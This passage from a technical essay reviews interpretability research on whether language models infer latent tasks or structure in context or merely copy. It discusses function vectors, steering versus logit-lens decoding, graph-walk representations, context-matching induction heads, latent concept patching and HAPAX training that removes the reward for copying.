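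This is good evidence that a model can infer a variable that governs the whole prompt. However, the variable has only two values here, and the model finishes by copying a token from the query. The model therefore infers a rule about what to copy, so copying and inference are not mutually exclusive.

### Vectors larger than anything the model produces

Wessel also built a function vector for each rule in Gemma 2-2B. Adding the vector at its natural size to ABA prompts without examples gave 2% accuracy. Multiplying it by 25 raised accuracy to 86%, but multiplying it by 100 gave 21.5%. Removing the retrieval heads cut accuracy from 86% to 13%, while removing the rule heads cut it to 65%. On ABB, removing the rule heads made no difference. The vector can thus replace much of the rule heads' output, but only at a size the model doesn't produce by itself.

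Shih and colleagues tested whether a successful function vector recreates the state that the model reaches on a correct prompt. They used one task for each of two models, chose settings where steering worked well, and started from prompts with shuffled labels. For comparison, they also replaced the state at the final position with the state from the matching correct prompt, either at a single layer or at that layer and every later one. The table is scaled so that 1 is the average gain in support for the right answer from replacing the state at that layer and every later one.

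| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's state at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at working size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the model's states on the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. The vectors that worked were 77 times the typical distance in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, so they did not restore the model's normal state there.

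This doesn't rule out a task state in the models. The edits were made early, at layers 7 and 8, and the final position can still attend to the shuffled examples in later layers. The model may form its task signal later or at other positions, a possibility that Shih and colleagues leave open. Two settings chosen for strong steering are also weak evidence about function vectors in general. Todd and colleagues' formula adds the summed head outputs without a multiplier, and their vectors still had large effects.

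Some other tests raise further doubts. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, did at least as well as the right function vector, though in Llama every comparison vector did much worse. Shih and colleagues also changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them. Part of the effect stayed tied to the original word, which we wouldn't expect from a signal meaning only "perform this task".

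### Steering where the answer can't be read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with the logit lens on 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens applies a model's last step to an earlier layer's activations to see which words they make most likely. Each steering vector was the average activation on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them.

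In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded even though the right answer was almost never among the lens's top ten words at any layer. (Nadaf counts steering as successful if accuracy exceeds 10%.) The reverse happened in only three combinations. A more flexible decoder, a small neural network trained on the activations, could read the answer in five of the ten cases.

This result is limited because Nadaf looked for the answer in *unsteered* activations, and the vector may have supplied something those activations lacked. Failing to find the answer also doesn't show that the task is absent. But Nadaf also examined the vectors themselves and found that even those with over 90% accuracy favoured incoherent sets of words. This suggests that they don't work by directly raising the logits of the right answers.

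The vectors may not specify the task either. Nadaf's prompts already name it, as in "The opposite of X is", so a vector could help just by making the model give a short answer in the expected form. Adding the vector for one task to a prompt that names another would test this. If the antonym vector helped as much with capitals as with opposites, it would not be specifying the antonym task.

A vector can also work without being extracted from the model's activations. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained vectors directly to produce correct answers in Llama-3.1-8B. These vectors outperformed extracted ones at every layer and still had some effect in late layers, where extracted ones largely fail.

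A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that the model inferred the task in the same way. For stronger evidence, Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, changed the state inside the model, and checked the next step. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the changed state in 80% and 91% of cases, and the result changed appropriately when they swapped the move. Todd and colleagues' vectors pass part of such a test, because they produce different correct answers for different queries. It is still unclear whether the model relies on the same signal when it processes the examples.

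### A task label is not a map

There is still considerable evidence for some kind of task signal, especially where a patch transfers a rule between prompts with no words in common, but the signal may be less abstract than the term "function vector" suggests. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the heads with the largest causal effects against those whose activations represent a task most similarly across formats, such as open questions and multiple choice. The top 20 heads of each kind barely overlap, so the heads that drive the answer are mostly not the ones that represent the task most generally.

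A fixed vector also leaves out part of what the examples do. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show that a head's output on a prompt with examples is exactly

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here *u′* is what the head would output if it didn't attend to the examples, *w* is the share of its attention that falls outside them, and *b* is the examples' contribution to its output. A fixed vector can approximate *b*, but it can't rescale *u′*, which changes with the query. Xiong and colleagues find that fixed vectors do well on simple tasks and poorly on those that need several steps of reasoning about the input.

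Function vectors support the structure account on the first half of the Bayesian formula, in which examples make one source more credible than others. "English to Spanish" is a latent property of the prompt, and a model that infers it has done more than copy. But the vector only needs to select a relation the model already knows. The weights already encode that "house" corresponds to "casa", so the examples don't need to teach the model how any two words are related.

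A graph of unrelated words has no such relation to select, so a "grid" signal alone couldn't supply the neighbours of "bird". Kim's tasks with arbitrary pairs of letters and numbers have the same limitation. A task signal could make the model answer with a number, but the model can learn that "A" goes with "1" only from the prompt, and it could do that by copying the pair.

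## Tasks and training in which copying is not enough

If a language model has inferred the grid behind a walk, we might expect it to use the grid for more than continuing the walk. Similarly, a passenger who has worked out the map of a metro line can answer questions about other parts of the line as well as guess the next stop.

### A map the model can't consult

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable for a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. Otherwise it is inert in that context, even if researchers can read it from the activations. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it outside the context that produced it.

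They tested four open models on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words: Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The grid prompts were walks, and the line prompts were random pairs of neighbours. The activations generally came to match the layout, although in a few cases the match later broke down.

The first test delays the prediction. These are chat models, so the experimenter can put the walk either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. When the walk is in the reply, the model continues it, and the next word comes directly after "bird". When the walk is in the user's message, several formatting tokens separate "bird" from the answer. Across 1,000 placements of the words, the models reliably named a valid neighbour when the walk was in the reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message. The geometry was about equally clear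 in both conditions, and the difference in performance remained even with a context of 1,500 tokens.

Literal copying predicts this gap. At the end of an unfinished walk, an induction head can match "bird" with earlier visits to "bird" and copy what came next. After the delay, the current token is a formatting token, so the model would first have to retrieve "bird" from the end of the walk and then look up what followed earlier visits to it. A model that had inferred the graph would also have to recover its position in it, so the gap doesn't refute the structure account. Some of the gap may also be unrelated to graphs, since Hu and Frank found in 2024 that delays hurt predictions in ordinary sentences too.

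### Applying a rule to the map

The second test, adaptive world modelling, requires a transition that the walk may never have shown. The prompt contains a walk and then several examples of a rule that maps each word to the word at a fixed offset. On the grid shown earlier, the rule "two steps down" maps "apple" to "box", "car" to "sun" and "house" to "code". The model then gets "bird" and should answer "plane". The walk never steps from "bird" to "plane", so looking up the successors of "bird" can't produce the answer.

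A one-step rule is easier to guess, because the answer has already followed the query word in the walk. Picking a random neighbour scores 53% and 52% on the two lines, and 33% and 31% on the two grids. The open models did poorly against these baselines. Their best results included about 40% on the 4×4 grid, for both the one-step and two-step rules.

The 40% for the two-step rule may look more impressive, since random neighbours are never right there. But a 4×4 grid has only eight pairs that fit "two steps down", and together they use all 16 words exactly once. Lepori and colleagues showed six of these pairs, which leaves three words besides the query. If all the examples differ, a model that avoids every word it has just seen in them, and picks among the rest, would score 33% without a map. (This baseline is a calculation from their design, not one they report.)

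The models could often apply the rule when they had the layout in writing. Accuracy was usually much higher when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid. Three rounds of walks and examples on the same grid didn't help, which makes it less likely that the models had simply failed to connect the examples with the walk.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the energy of the words in the walk with that of the same words in the examples, and found that the activations matched the grid less well in the examples. Neighbour mixing would explain this, because a word in an example no longer comes right after one of its neighbours, so previous-token heads mix in information from some other token.

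### Reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues gave the same rules to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. These models did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, both Gemini models scored close to 100%, so the rule itself was not the obstacle. Telling the models the grid's size and what the examples meant helped, but didn't bring them to full accuracy. All four models date from 2025, and later models may do better.

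Most of the models could still name a valid next word after a delay, and they were especially good at it on grids. A reasoning model can do this by searching the prompt for earlier occurrences of the last word and writing down what followed, which amounts to copying in text. The two-step rule requires it to assemble those pairs into a layout. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size, and the grading didn't require them to say where any word belonged on it.

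Written reasoning doesn't seem to be a simple fix either. Flash sometimes did much better with its reasoning switched off, while Pro often did worse when limited to 128 reasoning tokens. Whether these models succeed or fail is also weak evidence about the geometry of their activations, which outsiders can't inspect.

### Inert for which task?

These results weaken the strongest form of the structure account, in which the model builds a general map that any later computation can use. The open models encode the layout but hardly use it when the question changes.

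However, a model that fails on a new task may still use the representation in the original one. By Lepori and colleagues' definition, a map could be deployable for continuing a walk and inert for applying a rule. They also relied on the models' answers to infer that the map was inert, and didn't change the activations to see what depended on them. The relevant interventions for the original task are still Park and colleagues' edits and jackransome's removal of the map's directions, and the results of both are compatible with copying.

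Under the remaining, much narrower version of the structure account, some layers read neighbours off the map only when the walk continues. Such a map would be odd but possible, because the model is trained to predict the next token from its current position.

### Induction with a wider context

Copying can also do more than the literal rule suggests. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, by Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, uses sequences in which the right successor depends on the wider context. A small example with two chunks would be

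apple bird milk car

milk bird apple car

repeated many times in random order. After "bird", the literal copying predictor gives "milk" and "apple" 1/2 each. A reader who also notices the word before "bird" always knows which one comes next.

In the experiments, each sequence used eight random tokens in four different orders, with eight repetitions of each order. A harder version added a level in which the chunks recurred in fixed arrangements. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence.

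Saanum and colleagues found two kinds of induction head. Static heads, in earlier layers, attend to every token that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, whatever the context. Adaptive heads, in later layers, come to attend more to those that followed it in the right kind of chunk. The difference also appeared in ordinary text. One passage mentioned San Antonio and its Alamo and San Francisco and its bridge, then said something about liking the Alamo, and ended with the word "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio", while a static one attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco".

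To find out what determines which successors the adaptive heads favour, Saanum and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from a vector, on the output of every head. The probes classified whether the current chunk was the same type as the previous one. On the simpler sequences, probes on several heads were more than 90% accurate. The higher level was harder to decode, and the heads that carried it were in later layers. The researchers call all of these context matching heads.

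One of these heads, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, just attends to the previous token. It can still carry wider context, because by its layer the residual stream at the previous position may already hold information about the token before that, written by an earlier head. The head can then bring in information from two positions back, and a chain of such heads can reach further.

With this single head removed, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right context. Removing all heads with a decoding score above 85% sharply reduced both the models' accuracy and the induction heads' attention to the right successor. Removing the same number of other heads had a much smaller effect. These removal experiments are stronger evidence than the probes alone.

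The circuit extends induction by matching several tokens instead of one. Its last step is still to find an earlier occurrence and copy what followed, and, as described earlier, removing the induction heads brought the two smaller models down to chance. A rule that matches longer stretches of text would be enough to make the model's predictions fit the chunk it is in, though we could also describe the result as inferring a hidden context.

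Longer matches don't help with the graph task, because the next step of a random walk depends only on the current word. The word before "bird" adds no information about what comes next. A copier that required both words to match would have fewer examples to learn from, about 29 instead of 88 in a full-length walk for a typical predecessor, and it would still give no support to a withheld neighbour. Saanum and colleagues doubt that their circuit is powerful enough for puzzles that require abstract relations.

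### Patching a country that no prompt names

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) looks for a hidden step in the model's reasoning. A typical prompt is "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and the answer is "Ottawa". Each example pairs a city with its country's capital but never names the country. The model could go straight from city to capital or first work out "Canada".

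To tell these apart, the researchers patched between prompts that ask for different things:

1. Run Gemma-2-27B on a prompt that pairs universities with calling codes and ends with EPFL, a university in Switzerland. The answer is 41.
2. Run it on a prompt that pairs cities with capitals and ends with Birmingham. The answer is London.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the output of a few attention heads at the last position with their output from the first run.
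4. Check whether "Bern" has become more likely.

"Bern" isn't the right answer to either prompt. If the heads carry the first prompt's answer, the patch should make "41" more likely. It should make "Bern" more likely only if they carry something like "Switzerland", which later layers turn into a capital.

Patching just two heads in layer 24 put the corresponding capital among the model's top ten predictions at least 73% of the time, and first more than 40% of the time. Before the patch, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The model gives almost no support to the capital when the prompt asks for a calling code, so the patch was unlikely to be copying over an already computed "Bern". Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, responded to whether the prompt asked for a capital or a code and hardly at all to the country.

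The effect grew with the number of examples. With two, the patch had much less effect, even though the heads' outputs already differed somewhat by country. The smaller Gemma-2-2B, which was less accurate on these prompts, had only a weak and noisy version of the same mechanism.

Unlike the patches between grid and ring walks, this design tests for an answer that the source run had no reason to produce. It is good evidence that the model composes two facts. But the facts come from training, as with function vectors, and "Switzerland" is a property of the last query, not of the source that generated the whole prompt. An equivalent result on the graph would require the model to compose facts it learned only from the walk.

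### Halfway between two rules

The same paper also studies tasks with a numerical parameter. In "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," the rule is to add an offset of 4, so the answer is 6. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on such sequences, each using one of several offsets. For each offset, they averaged the output of the second attention layer over 200 sequences to get a task vector.

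With 4, 8 or 16 offsets, these vectors lay almost exactly on a straight line, in order of size. To test whether the model used that order, the researchers mixed the vectors of the smallest and largest offsets:

$$t_\beta = (1-\beta)\,t_{\text{smallest}} + \beta\,t_{\text{largest}}$$

If the smallest offset is 1 and the largest is 10, a mixture with β = 1/3 should make the model add 4. The intended answer was usually the model's top prediction and almost always among its top three. Neither original vector represents adding 4, so the mixture can't have worked by restoring a stored answer.

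A second model predicted points on a circle whose radius it had to infer from the earlier points. Its task vectors formed a smooth curve ordered by radius, and mixing two of them moved the predicted points to a circle of intermediate size. In the addition task, the vectors did not always form a simple line. With 32 offsets, they formed something like a small helix, with odd and even offsets on separate arcs.

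These experiments avoid a weakness of the graph-family steering vector. Making predictions less certain could raise the graph-family contrast, but it wouldn't make a model add exactly 4. The experiments show that a transformer can infer a hidden parameter from its prompt and use it systematically. But the researchers trained these small models only on this family of tasks, so training directly rewarded inferring the parameter. Llama-3.1-8B had no comparable training on grids of unrelated words.

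### Training without a reward for copying

All the interventions so far change a finished model. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead. Language models learn by adjusting their weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly they predicted each token. The method, called HAPAX, leaves out the loss at every position that an induction head could have predicted. Position *j* doesn't count if the pair of tokens that ends there has already occurred in the same context:

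$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \quad \text{for some } i < j$$

In "apple bird milk apple bird", the training loss leaves out the second "bird" because "bird" has already followed "apple". It includes the second "apple" because "apple" has not followed "milk" before. The model still receives the whole text as input, but training doesn't reward it for predicting the repeat.

Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the positions. They tested both models on repeated random tokens, on extractive tasks, whose answers are in the prompt, and on abstractive tasks, whose answers the model has to supply itself. Each few-shot prompt had five examples. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, except in the first row.

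| Test | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Extractive: choose the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Abstractive: average of 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same 34 tasks, answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Abstractive: past tense of a verb | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Abstractive: sentiment of a text | 64.6% | 17.4% |
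| Sentiment, correct label excluded from the examples | 2.7% | 36.8% |

A third model, trained for 5,000 steps with the same number of positions excluded at random, repeated random tokens correctly 93.5% of the time. The loss of copying therefore came from which positions HAPAX excluded, not how many. On abstractive tasks, HAPAX did about as well as normal training on average, and its abilities appeared at a similar point in training.

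The fourth row comes from a check for label copying. Some abstractive tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, so Şahin and colleagues also used prompts that exclude it. On those prompts, 28 tasks showed a significant difference, and HAPAX did better on 26 of them. But this check can also penalise sensible inference, because if all five examples have the label "negative", a good Bayesian learner would also expect "negative" next. Translation and past tense are cleaner comparisons, because excluding the answer makes almost no difference to them, and HAPAX did at least slightly better on both.

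### Removing a reward can create another

HAPAX removes the reward for copying, but it also rewards the opposite. The model gets credit only at positions where the next token has not followed the current token before, so it does better by avoiding every token that has.

Some of the HAPAX model's advantage on abstractive tasks may come from avoiding wrong answers that the examples suggest. Among the ten HAPAX heads whose attention looked most like induction, six lowered the probability of the token that copying would produce, compared with two in the normal model. The HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated passages of ordinary text fell over the course of training. It also did better on sentiment when the right label was missing from the examples, which would be strange if it merely ignored earlier labels.

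Copying didn't disappear completely either. By the end of training, accuracy on random repeats was 66% lower than in the normal model, which leaves about 30%. A stricter version, which also excluded positions where similar tokens had occurred, reduced copying by 89%. It averaged only 10.9% on abstractive tasks, but it excluded more than half of all positions, which may have removed useful training too. It still did better than the normal model at translation.

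Şahin and colleagues had first tried more direct methods. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. When they repeatedly reset the weights of emerging induction heads in a smaller model, it formed about three times as many as usual. The first result also suggests that ablation studies that choose heads by where they attend may miss some that copy.

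### What changing the training can show

Patching and ablation show which parts a finished model uses, but not whether it could have learned the task without them or whether one ability had to develop before another. Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads form at about the same time as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, and suggested that their formation causes much of the improvement. Yin and Steinhardt later raised the possibility that induction heads help models develop function-vector heads later in training.

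HAPAX tests both ideas. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads abruptly reached induction scores above 80%. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 80%, and it developed gradually. Function-vector heads formed anyway, and removing them still hurt performance on abstractive tasks. These abilities therefore don't require a sudden, strong growth of induction heads, at least at this model size. They might still require weak induction, since some remained in the HAPAX model.

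The experiment also clarifies what Olsson and colleagues measured when they compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. On this measure, the normal model improved suddenly and the HAPAX model got worse over training. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that literal copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models performed about the same. The original measure mostly tracks copying, so we would expect it to be closely linked to induction heads.

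A training experiment has the opposite limitation to patching. HAPAX shows what a model can learn when copying isn't rewarded, but a normally trained model may solve the same tasks differently. There is some evidence that it does, since removing the top two previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX models lost accuracy more gradually. The main comparison also uses only one run of each kind, although two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. Both kinds of model had low accuracy on many of the tasks.

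No one seems to have tested a HAPAX model on the graph tracing task. Its accuracy on an ordinary walk would be hard to interpret because it is trained to avoid neighbours it has already seen, so withholding an edge would be a better test. After a walk that never crosses between "bird" and "milk", a HAPAX model should tend to avoid "apple" and "car". If it then favoured "milk" over the equally distant words from the earlier example, literal copying could not explain the preference.
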